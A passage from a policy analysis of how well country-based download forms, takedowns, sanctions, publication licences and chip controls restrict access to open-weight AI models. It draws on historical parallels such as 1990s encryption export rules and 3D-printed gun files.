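Dunivin (2026), in *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, provides more direct evidence about downloadable models. Dunivin searched 21 million scientific articles for the names of AI models and used trained classifiers to separate papers whose authors had used a model from those that only mentioned one. The comparison between countries covers papers that used a single family of models, such as GPT or Llama. After adjusting for date and research field, Dunivin estimated these shares for 2026:

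| Family used | Papers with an author at a Chinese institution | Papers with no observed link to China |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese open-weight models | 37.1% | 9.2% |
| Other open-weight models | 15.0% | 18.5% |

The second row is the relevant row for Meta's form, because Llama made up about half of the use of non-Chinese open-weight models in these papers. Researchers at Chinese institutions used non-Chinese open-weight models almost a fifth less than researchers with no link to China.

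For a rough estimate of the form's effect, suppose Llama accounts for half of the 18.5%, or about 9 percentage points, and Meta's refusals caused the whole 3.5-point gap. Chinese researchers would then be using Llama nearly 40% less than they otherwise would, which is a substantial reduction but far from a complete block.

The real effect could be much smaller. Chinese researchers may prefer Qwen because it handles Chinese well, costs less to use or is familiar to their colleagues. Dunivin also looked at papers by people with Chinese names working outside China, who would seldom face a refusal aimed at that country. These researchers were 6.2 percentage points more likely than authors with no link to China to choose a Chinese open-weight model, which suggests that language and professional networks matter even without a refusal.

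The reduction in access could also be larger. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google refuse to offer their hosted models in China, so researchers there have an extra reason to want weights they can download. Without Meta's form, they might have used Llama more than researchers elsewhere.

Llama's share also fell overall, from 12.0% of all papers that used a single model family in 2025 to 8.6% in 2026, while Qwen's reached 22.0%. Dunivin could identify an author's country for only about 40% of the 2026 papers that used Qwen, so the country data are incomplete.

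A better study would compare downloads of the same model in the same country with and without a form. Hugging Face receives the IP address of everyone who downloads from it, and Meta knows whom it has refused. If the two companies combined these records, they could measure how downloads in each country change when a developer adds or removes a form, and how many refused users later download a re-upload. They would still miss copies shared through Chinese platforms and USB sticks.

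### Who gives up, and who waits?

Applicants whom Meta approves usually get access quickly. According to one research project's guide, *Instructions for downloading LLaMA LLM model*, approval typically takes less than 30 minutes. Meta wrote in its instructions for Llama 3 that requests "used to take up to one hour". One approval covered all the Llama 3 models.

A download form delays a refused applicant until they find another copy, and one of Llama 3.1 was available within a day of its release. Some people will never look for another copy. A form that relies on a country menu is especially likely to stop honest applicants, since a dishonest one can choose a different country, so the people it excludes may not be the ones the developer or the government most wants to exclude.

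Universities and companies have the strongest reasons to respect a refusal, because they have legal departments and may depend on American partners, suppliers or customers. A university in Shanghai might decide not to use a re-upload of Llama, even if Meta's licence allows it, to avoid having to defend using it to a partner in California.

But staff may not follow their organisation's policy. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders by the research company Gartner. In 69% of their organisations, managers suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited public AI tools. The survey was mostly about workplace rules, not country restrictions, but an engineer who breaks workplace rules may well ignore those too.

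Hobbyists and students can switch models, as the French student whom Meta refused did by moving to Qwen. Such a switch reduces the use of Llama but not of AI. This is enough for a developer who only wants to avoid supplying certain people, but it does little to help a government keep a capability out of a country unless the refused model is much better than anything else available there.

Gomes argues that restrictions can reduce oversight by pushing people towards informal channels and suppliers outside Western regulation. The argument is plausible for hosted services, whose operators can monitor users. It is less convincing for weights, since a developer can't see what people do with them even after approving a form. Much of Gomes's evidence is also about other products, including at least $160 million worth of smuggled AI chips. Qwen has grown in countries that Meta does not refuse, so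 refusals can't be the main reason for its success.

Download forms probably hinder state-backed teams less than other users, though nobody has measured the effect. These teams can ask someone abroad to apply, download a copy that someone else has re-uploaded, or wait a few weeks. The Chinese military researchers who developed ChatBIT, for example, probably used the first LLaMA model, which had already leaked. A delay might matter to a team that needed the newest model immediately, but most government projects last far longer than the time between a model's release and the first copy available without a form.

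For the largest models, hardware may be a bigger obstacle than the form. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) points out that people with permission to download a model may still be unable to run it. Gomes cites a count of only 39 countries with public cloud data centres, 30 of which offered the graphics chips that AI models normally need. Leila in Tehran could run a compressed Llama model with 8 billion parameters on a good home computer, but not the version with 405 billion.

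The people who can run the largest models mostly work for companies, universities and governments. A form may therefore reduce use by cautious companies and universities but have very little effect on use by governments.

### Websites that block whole countries

Researchers have also measured how often websites refuse visitors because of their location. *A Bestiary of Blocking* (2018) lists economic sanctions as one motive, as when American websites block Cuba and Iran. Other motives include preventing fraud and avoiding the cost of serving countries where a company has few customers.

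People who are blocked often can't tell why. *Exploring Server-side Blocking of Regions* (2018) describes a small test in which some websites opened from the United States but not from Pakistan or several places in Africa. Some of these sites showed only the words "Access Denied". Pakistan was not under a US embargo, so such refusals shouldn't all be attributed to sanctions.

A larger project, *ICLab* (2019), tested websites from locations around the world. In 21 countries, it received error 451 (unavailable for legal reasons) from a total of 23 websites. It also found six web addresses that returned the more general error 403 with a notice about the visitor's location. The number of location blocks was probably higher, since many websites don't give a reason for blocking a visitor.

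These studies count refusals but don't show how many people got the same material elsewhere or estimate how much access an embargo removes. The screenshots from Tehran that Jafarbeklou describes show that Iranians are still being blocked, but they come from one person's attempts and can't provide that estimate.

Blocking a website should reduce access more than blocking a model download, because people have to get past the block on every visit, not just once. A platform-wide block also covers re-uploaded copies of a model, which a developer's form does not. Refusals may therefore reduce use of open-weight models more in Iran, where several foreign services block connections, than in China, where people can download copies from domestic sites.

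### Encryption downloads in the 1990s

The United States tried to screen software downloads by country in the 1990s, when it treated most encryption programs as munitions. Exporters needed a State Department licence to send one anywhere except Canada. According to FindLaw's *United States Export Controls And The Internet*, the department informally expected a download site to refuse connections from outside the United States, or to issue a temporary username and password after verifying that the request came from the United States or Canada. It also expected the site to make users read and accept a notice about export controls.

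The best-known program was PGP, which the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released in 1991 to let people encrypt their email. It soon spread abroad. Federal prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for about three years before closing the case in January 1996 without charges. From 1994 the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) distributed PGP through a page that asked people to confirm that the export rules allowed them to have it, but copies still reached Europe. In 1997, volunteers there rebuilt a newer version by scanning source code that PGP's publisher had printed in books, which the rules let people export.

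The screens therefore failed to keep PGP out of other countries, but they may have reduced the use of strong encryption. Netscape offered foreigners a version of its web browser with much weaker encryption, and many people used it because it was easy to get. MIT's page also seems to have protected MIT legally, since the government never prosecuted it for distributing PGP.

In January 2000, the Bureau of Export Administration (now BIS) dropped most of these screens. *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) exempted publicly available encryption source code and "retail" products, including programs that people could download free or anonymously. The bureau kept screening for some other encryption products, mainly to stop foreign governments from getting them. It did not lift the restrictions on Cuba, Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Sudan and Syria.

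A second rule, effective 19 October 2000, extended the exemption to free programs compiled from public source code and made it easier to export encryption to the European Union and eight other countries. The Bureau of Export Administration said it wanted to keep American companies from being at a disadvantage after the EU relaxed its own controls.

This history suggests that competition can make a government less committed to screening downloads, even if screening has some effect. American companies face similar competition from Qwen and DeepSeek. But the bureau did not cite leaked copies as its reason for changing the rules, so relaxing them does not prove that it considered download screens useless.

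The comparison with weights is also limited because weights are harder to recreate. A skilled programmer abroad could write an encryption program from published mathematics, without any American code, but recreating Llama's weights from a description would also require a huge amount of data and computing power. Refusing access to weights could therefore have had a larger effect than refusing access to PGP if other developers hadn't released good models of their own. Delay also matters more for weights, since a good encryption program can remain useful for many years and an AI model may be out of date within a year.

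### Files for 3D-printed guns

Files for printing guns spread much as LLaMA did. In May 2013 Defense Distributed, a group in Texas, posted the design of the Liberator, a pistol made mostly with a 3D printer. Within days, the State Department told the group to take the files down. By then people had downloaded them about 100,000 times, and file-sharing sites had copies.

In 2018 the US government settled a lawsuit with Defense Distributed and agreed to let it publish its designs. A federal judge in Seattle blocked publication on 31 July, but the group could still send files privately to people in the United States. It began selling them to American customers that way, and later limited its online library to users in the country.

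This arrangement kept a legal supplier from openly serving the whole world, but people in other countries could already get copies of the designs. Foreign designers also made their own, which an American download page could not restrict because it had never hosted them. In 2020 a man in Germany published plans for the FGC-9, a semi-automatic gun that rebels in Myanmar later built.

One person can do serious harm with one printed gun, so it matters a great deal whether any copy of a gun file reaches the restricted country. A developer that refuses to supply model weights to Iran because of a general embargo may care more about how many people it supplies. Gun files are also much smaller than most models, but someone who downloads one still needs a printer, other materials and some skill to make a working weapon.

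### What the form shows about the developer

A form can protect a developer legally even if people in refused countries get the weights elsewhere. FindLaw's advice for companies that offered proprietary software online in the 1990s set out four steps:

- Block access from embargoed countries, as far as the technology allows.
- Tell users about the export restrictions.
- Have them certify that they are eligible and will follow the rules.
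- Compare names and addresses with government lists, as far as is feasible.

FindLaw described these four steps as ways to ensure good-faith compliance, not as a guarantee that no prohibited person would get the software. A developer of open-weight models could take all four today with a location check, a notice, a checkbox and a name search. If someone in Tehran then downloaded a copy that a stranger had re-uploaded, that alone would not show the developer was careless.

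In January 2000, the Bureau of Export Administration said that posting public encryption source code where anyone could download it would not, by itself, establish that the person posting it knew of a prohibited export. That person also would not have to investigate who was downloading the code. A developer could therefore meet its export-control duties for this code without a download form, although it still could not knowingly send the code to an embargoed country.

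That rule did not cover sanctions. A form is therefore more useful in a sanctions case, where OFAC can reduce the penalty for a company that took precautions.

How well a download form protects the developer depends on what the developer does with the answers. If it automatically approves someone who selects Iran, or keeps supplying an approved user after learning that they regularly pass files to a sanctioned laboratory, that would be evidence against it. But a developer can show that it took reasonable care with its own downloads without keeping every copy out of a country.

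## Would controls on hosts, publishers or model exports work better?

Instead of relying on download forms, governments could put duties on the companies that store or run open-weight models, sanction their developers, or require a licence to publish weights. A publishing licence could do the most to stop a model from spreading because it would apply before copies exist, but it would face serious constitutional objections in the United States. Controls imposed after release can make a model harder to get and may slow its developer's next one, but existing copies keep working.

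| Control | What it could reduce | What it would probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| Removal from download sites | Downloads by casual users and cautious companies | Copies on foreign sites and private computers |
| Customer checks by companies that run models | Anonymous use of models too large for a home computer | People with their own hardware or a foreign supplier |
| Putting a developer on the Entity List | The developer's access to American chips and other controlled items | Weights the developer publishes |
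| Putting a developer on the SDN list | Its accounts, sales and contracts with Americans | Copies that other people already hold |
| A licence before publication | The release itself | Releases by developers in other countries |

### The 2026 dispute over Chinese models

Until 2026, the American debate was mostly about keeping US models from foreigners. In July, officials began to consider whether Americans should be able to use Chinese models. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had come close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). The administration was weighing sanctions against laboratories it accused of copying American models through distillation. SiliconANGLE's *US Treasury Secretary Bessent threatens sanctions against Chinese AI model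 makers* (2026) reported Scott Bessent's threat on 21 July, and Stanciuc's *US threatens to sanction Chinese AI; Huang pushes back* (2026) gave the stated reason as "IP theft".

Three days later, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and other companies published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026). Google and OpenAI signed later. The signatories accept that developers lose control of weights after releasing them, and that modified versions are hard to trace. They still oppose a ban, because people defending against cyberattacks need models as capable as the attackers'. They want the government to help start-ups and researchers get computing power, and to use targeted laws against unlawful copying.

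The letter is better evidence of what the industry wants than of whether open weights are safe. Nvidia sells the chips that run the models, and many other signatories sell cloud services or apps built on them. Hugging Face and GitHub also signed, and a law on hosting would affect them directly.

Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models and called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He argued that stopping American businesses from using Chinese weights would not prevent cyberattacks or biological attacks, because legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be the attackers.

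In late September and early October, someone breached several of South Korea's largest banks, reportedly using a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model, according to the House Homeland Security Committee (2026). A rule about which models American companies may use would have made no difference.

Critics doubted Anthropic's motives because it sells closed models that compete with free ones. Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, accused the company of wanting to ban everything that makes open-weight models good. According to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026), David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had already warned that closer scrutiny of open models could become regulatory capture, in which rules protect large companies from competitors.

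The United States had not broadly banned Chinese open-weight models by mid-October, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026). Members of Congress were instead trying to restrict the government's use of them. A House bill introduced on 1 October, the China FIREWALL Act, would stop federal agencies from buying Chinese models or software built on them. The Senate's proposed defence bill for 2027 would require the Department of Defense to prohibit models from developers including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Tencent.

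The Senate bill also covers models "substantially derived" from the prohibited ones through fine-tuning, distillation, compression or merging. This would close a loophole, but contractors may find it hard to comply. A company that fine-tuned an American model on answers from Qwen, for example, would have to decide whether the result was substantially derived from Qwen. A contractor that bought the finished product might not know that Qwen had been used.

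### What hosts could do

Download sites such as Hugging Face store the files of open-weight models, while other companies run the models on their own servers and charge for access. A law could require either kind of host to remove certain models or check its customers.

The closest American precedent for a removal law is the 2024 TikTok statute, which prohibited app stores and hosting companies from distributing or supporting the app unless its Chinese parent company, ByteDance, sold it. The maximum penalty was $5,000 for each user. The Supreme Court upheld the law on 17 January 2025, and Apple and Google removed the app from their American stores the next day.

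A law like the one against TikTok could quickly remove a model from large American sites. But a company that had already downloaded Kimi K3 could keep using it after Hugging Face deleted the page. The TikTok law threatened to cut off even people who had already installed the app, because TikTok cannot work without its servers.

Congress would probably have to pass a new law, because the TikTok statute covers apps and websites, not weights. The president's emergency powers under IEEPA are a doubtful alternative. In 2020 two federal judges blocked restrictions on TikTok imposed under IEEPA, partly because that law exempts informational materials. A developer or host would probably argue that weights are also informational materials.

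Removal would also be incomplete, because derivative models are hard to trace. The House Homeland Security Committee's investigators asked Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor about their use of Chinese models, and concluded that much of the American economy's use of them is hard to track. A site could require uploaders to name the original model, but some would lie and others might not know which model theirs came from.

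Companies that run models can check a customer repeatedly and cut off someone who starts planning an attack. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) says that firms providing access to models are often the best positioned to deal with misuse. This is especially true of the largest models. Webster notes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that running the most capable models at full capacity can take millions of dollars' worth of hardware. Few people own that much, so most would have to use a hosting company.

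Customers could still avoid the checks by using a host in another country, or by renting bare servers and loading the weights themselves, since the server company may not know which model they are running. The checks also would not affect the compressed speech-recognition model on Leila's own computer in Tehran.

### Sanctions on a developer

The Entity List and the SDN list would have very different effects on a Chinese developer. The Entity List restricts exports to the developer but does not stop Americans from downloading what the developer publishes, so Hugging Face could keep the model's page online.

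Putting a company on the Entity List does little to restrict its published weights. Zhipu, the company behind Z.ai and the GLM models, is listed, but anyone can download its models. The House Homeland Security Committee reports that in September 2026 an American developer tested Zhipu's newest open-weight model and found that it could build complete cyber exploits by itself. The committee describes the model's capabilities as comparable to those of Mythos Preview, an American model considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier.

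The listing may still have slowed Zhipu by making American chips harder to get, though nobody can observe how good its models would have been otherwise. Slower progress could make its future models weaker, but it wouldn't reduce the number of copies of the current ones.

The US government has hesitated to add more developers to the Entity List. By June 2026 an interagency panel had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing (Stan, 2026, *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*). As of 15 October, the administration had not listed any Chinese open-weight developer over distillation. A House Homeland Security Committee report on 20 November still recommended that the government "impose costs on illicit extraction", so Bessent's threat had apparently not satisfied Congress.

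Putting a developer on the SDN list would be far more severe. If OFAC listed Moonshot, Americans could no longer pay it for API access, sign contracts with it or provide it with services. Hugging Face would almost certainly have to close Moonshot's account. OFAC could list a small laboratory fairly easily, but listing Alibaba or Tencent would disrupt a lot of trade unrelated to AI.

The effect on copies posted by other people is less clear, but OFAC has faced a similar question. In August 2022 it sanctioned Tornado Cash, a program that hides where cryptocurrency comes from. GitHub removed its code and suspended some contributors' accounts. The next month OFAC said sanctions did not prohibit Americans from copying the open-source code and putting it online for others to view, and GitHub restored it. In November 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that OFAC could not block parts of Tornado Cash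 that nobody could own, control or change. OFAC lifted the sanctions in March 2025.

By analogy with OFAC's advice on Tornado Cash, an American who already has Kimi K3 could probably keep it and share it, since neither requires dealing with Moonshot. The informational-materials exemption would also help. But the Tornado Cash advice was about code that people could read, and most people download weights to run them. OFAC also defines property broadly enough to include copyrights and contracts, so it could argue that Moonshot still has an interest in weights it released under a licence. Hosts would probably delete their copies before the law was clear, as GitHub did with Tornado Cash's code.

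Supporters of sanctions mainly want to deter distillation. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group, backs a House bill on distillation, H.R. 8283, and wants penalties that "make such attacks cost more than they yield". Such penalties could deter a company that depends on American customers or cloud services, but a developer with strong support from Beijing and mostly Asian customers has much less to lose.

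### A licence before publication

A government could require developers to get permission before they publish weights. BIS could do this by removing some models from the published exclusion, as it already does with files for printing guns. It could also act against one company immediately with an "is informed" letter, as it did against Anthropic in June 2026. According to Lawfare, such a letter needs no public notice and comment.

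Congress might create a broader government power to block unsafe models. Senate negotiators were drafting a bill to do this in September 2026 (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). If the bill covered open-weight models, officials could stop a release while the developer still held the only copies, which they can't do with download forms, takedown requests or sanctions.

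The main legal obstacle in the United States is the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Posting weights looks like publishing, and a rule requiring government permission to publish is a prior restraint, which courts very rarely accept. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. A year earlier, a panel of another appeals court had ruled in *Bernstein* that requiring a license to export encryption source code was an unconstitutional prior restraint, but the court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case and never issued a new one.

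The government could reply that weights are not much like source code, which programmers write partly for other people to read. Weights are billions of numbers produced by training, and hardly anyone downloads them to read. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), an appeals court upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did, not any ideas it expressed. Under that approach, the government needs an important reason unrelated to speech and must not restrict much more speech than necessary.

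Preventing people from making biological weapons would easily be an important enough reason to require a licence. A licence that applied only to models shown by testing to have that ability might survive a legal challenge, but one that applied to every large model would restrict many harmless releases. Developers can also answer the comparison with DVDs by pointing out that researchers study weights to learn how models work, and share altered weights to show what they have found.

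Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech but argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections. The Supreme Court required such protections in film censorship in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). A censor had to decide quickly, go to court to stop a film, and prove there that the film was unprotected. In export licensing, by contrast, the applicant has to persuade BIS, and Congress has exempted most export-control decisions from ordinary court review. BIS licensing of weights would therefore be easier to defend in court if Congress first wrote a new procedure for it.

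The First Amendment could also protect Americans who want foreign weights. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made the post office hold communist propaganda from abroad until the addressee asked for it. The Court relied on Americans' right to receive the material, not on the foreign publishers' rights. If weights count as speech, a law against hosting Chinese models would face the same objection, although the TikTok decision shows that courts can uphold restrictions on national security grounds.

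The practical objection is that American licences bind only people within reach of American law. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) argues that domestic rules penalising open weights would favour closed systems and leave leadership in open models to other countries. This is a serious problem if a Chinese developer is about to release an equally capable model. It matters less if the American model is well ahead of any competitor, because even a few months' delay could give people time to prepare.

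### China's draft export controls

China, whose developers publish the best open-weight models, may soon require export licences for some of them. On 16 October 2026 its Commerce Ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not using them through a website, app or API. Technology already public through open-source releases or papers would be exempt. Exporters of open-source technology would get simpler licensing.

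A model such as DeepSeek's R1, whose weights are already public, would therefore seem not to need a licence. DeepSeek might need one to release its next model, which is not yet public. American law is less restrictive for publishers, because its exclusion for published material has no separate approval process for new releases. The outcome also depends on what the ministry counts as open source. Tencent's Hunyuan licence excludes whole countries, and it is unclear whether a release under those terms would qualify for the simpler procedure.

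Under the draft, China's ministry would control the transfer of the model itself but not hosted use, which is almost the reverse of the American order against Anthropic. China's approach is more practical in one respect, because a company can cut off a hosted service later but cannot recall a download.

China's commerce ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one of its aims was to prevent misuse. But until a final list takes effect, companies have to register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) concludes that Beijing is making clear that it can cut off the supply of open models, though it is not doing so.

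In July, before the proposal, Reuters reported that the ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting overseas access to their most advanced models. The options included barring public release (CNAS, 2026). On 1 October, *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier* (Fedasiuk, 2026) said China's most powerful models were unlikely to remain freely downloadable.

Beijing also has good reasons to keep the models open. Webster points out that open releases bring Chinese companies attention, investment and talent, and let those with too few chips reach customers they could not serve from their own servers. Webster doubts that fear of dissidents would lead the government to restrict releases, because it already monitors the internet closely and the largest models need expensive hardware. A cyber threat to China's own interests seems more likely to do so. When Webster wrote in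 August, an American and British government analysis had found recent Chinese models well behind in offensive cyber ability. The test of Zhipu's model a month later suggests that this reason for tolerating open releases may not last.

### Countries that depend on Chinese weights

A Chinese restriction would affect governments that are building their own AI on models developed elsewhere. CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* describes the October draft as a possible shift in Beijing's long-standing support for open-weight models and considers its implications for AI sovereignty (a country's control over the AI it relies on).

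*Open Weights and Sovereign AI* draws on an index of 139 government-backed AI projects in 56 jurisdictions outside the United States and China. Fifty of the projects develop language models. Of the 40 that disclose how they do so, 17 are training a model from scratch, 19 are building on existing open weights, and four are doing both. So 23 of the 40 depend at least partly on weights that someone else released, though not always Chinese ones.

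These governments would keep the copies they have but lose the next version, and a national model built on a two-year-old base could fall behind quickly. Lawfare quotes a Malaysian description of Chinese open-weight models as "something you can control". That is true of a downloaded model, but Malaysia does not control whether Beijing allows the next release. The research institute Stanford HAI warned in December 2025 that the Chinese government's support for open weights is not guaranteed to continue.

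Lawfare also compares free weights with the subsidised telecoms equipment that China once supplied to countries such as Ethiopia. On this view, free weights help sell the costly data centres, chips and services needed to use them. If so, China has a commercial reason not to restrict them too much. It could instead offer the newest models to friendly governments on special terms, which would give it more influence than either publishing them openly or banning their export completely.

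American restrictions can create the same dependence. A government that cannot count on American weights has more reason to build on Chinese ones, and a Chinese ban would have the reverse effect. In September 2026 Congress was advancing a gentler approach, a bill to promote American open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones (The Star, *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI*, 2026).

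### Controls before a model exists

Khawam, writing in Lawfare in September 2026, argues that export controls can still work against open-weight models, but only at the right chokepoints, meaning steps that a developer cannot easily avoid and that few suppliers control. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2025), a Washington think tank, lists several: chips, the networks linking them, advanced memory and knowledge of how to build models. It argues that controlling these can raise China's costs and delay its progress.

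Chips are a better target than weights because they are harder to smuggle, and training a leading model takes thousands of them. Amodei considers chip controls the most direct way to stop an authoritarian government from building more powerful models than the United States has. They work whether China publishes a model or keeps it secret. According to a Just Security article that is generally sceptical of export controls, controls on advanced chipmaking equipment still impose meaningful costs and delays, but are unlikely to decide who leads in AI while people around the world are improving open-weight models.

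Amodei also wants to stop large-scale distillation, because it lets a developer with few chips build a much better model. Anthropic told customers in October that its new defences had cut by 90% to 99% the amount of reasoning outsiders could extract from its models, and that it had banned tens of thousands of accounts. A determined developer might still get enough, since DeepSeek needed only 800,000 samples for its Llama-based models. A 99% cut would leave an operation that had been collecting 100 million answers with a million, though it would be much more damaging if the operation needed all 100 million.

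Amodei's third proposal is mandatory safety testing of every sufficiently capable model before release, whether open or closed. Testing measures what a model can do, so it doesn't require guessing the intentions of the millions of people who might download it. But someone still has to decide what happens when a model fails. If the government can forbid publication of a model that fails, the test is effectively a licence and raises the same First Amendment problem. Amodei also concedes that testing would have to be global, including in China, to be effective.

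None of these controls does what a country-based download form does. A developer whose model passes its safety test must still decide whether to send it to Iran. Chip controls and testing can reduce the danger from the most capable models, but they cannot replace sanctions compliance for an ordinary speech-recognition model.

### Does restriction push people out of sight?

Opponents of broad controls argue that people will move to unmonitored suppliers. Tech Policy Press warns that restrictions can encourage companies to operate from more permissive countries and reduce "visibility into where models are actually going". Just Security adds that export controls on open models would force developers to verify their users, which would destroy the core of open access while doing little about misuse inside the United States. The law firm Mishcon de Reya argues that restricting access may favour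 large AI companies without stopping sophisticated attackers.

Some customers probably do switch. Fortune (2026) reported that Z.ai's shares rose more than 30% in one day shortly after the June 2026 order against Anthropic. But investors were also reacting to the release of GLM-5.2, and a share price does not show how many customers switched.

Whether displacement makes a control counterproductive depends on how much the authorities could see before. Suppose American hosting companies detect a share *d* of the people using their models for cyberattacks. A new customer check then drives all of the attackers away, and a share *m* of them carry on somewhere unmonitored while the rest give up. The share who go undetected was 1 − *d* before the check and is *m* afterwards, so the check makes things worse if

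*m* > 1 − *d*.

If the hosts had been catching half of the attackers, the check would backfire when more than half of the attackers moved. If the hosts had been catching only 5%, more than 95% would have to move. The argument is therefore strongest for hosting companies that monitor their customers well. For people who run weights on their own computers, the share caught, *d*, is close to zero, so a restriction can hardly make them less visible. It can still harm them in other ways. For example, someone who cannot use the official page may download a stranger's copy that has hidden changes.
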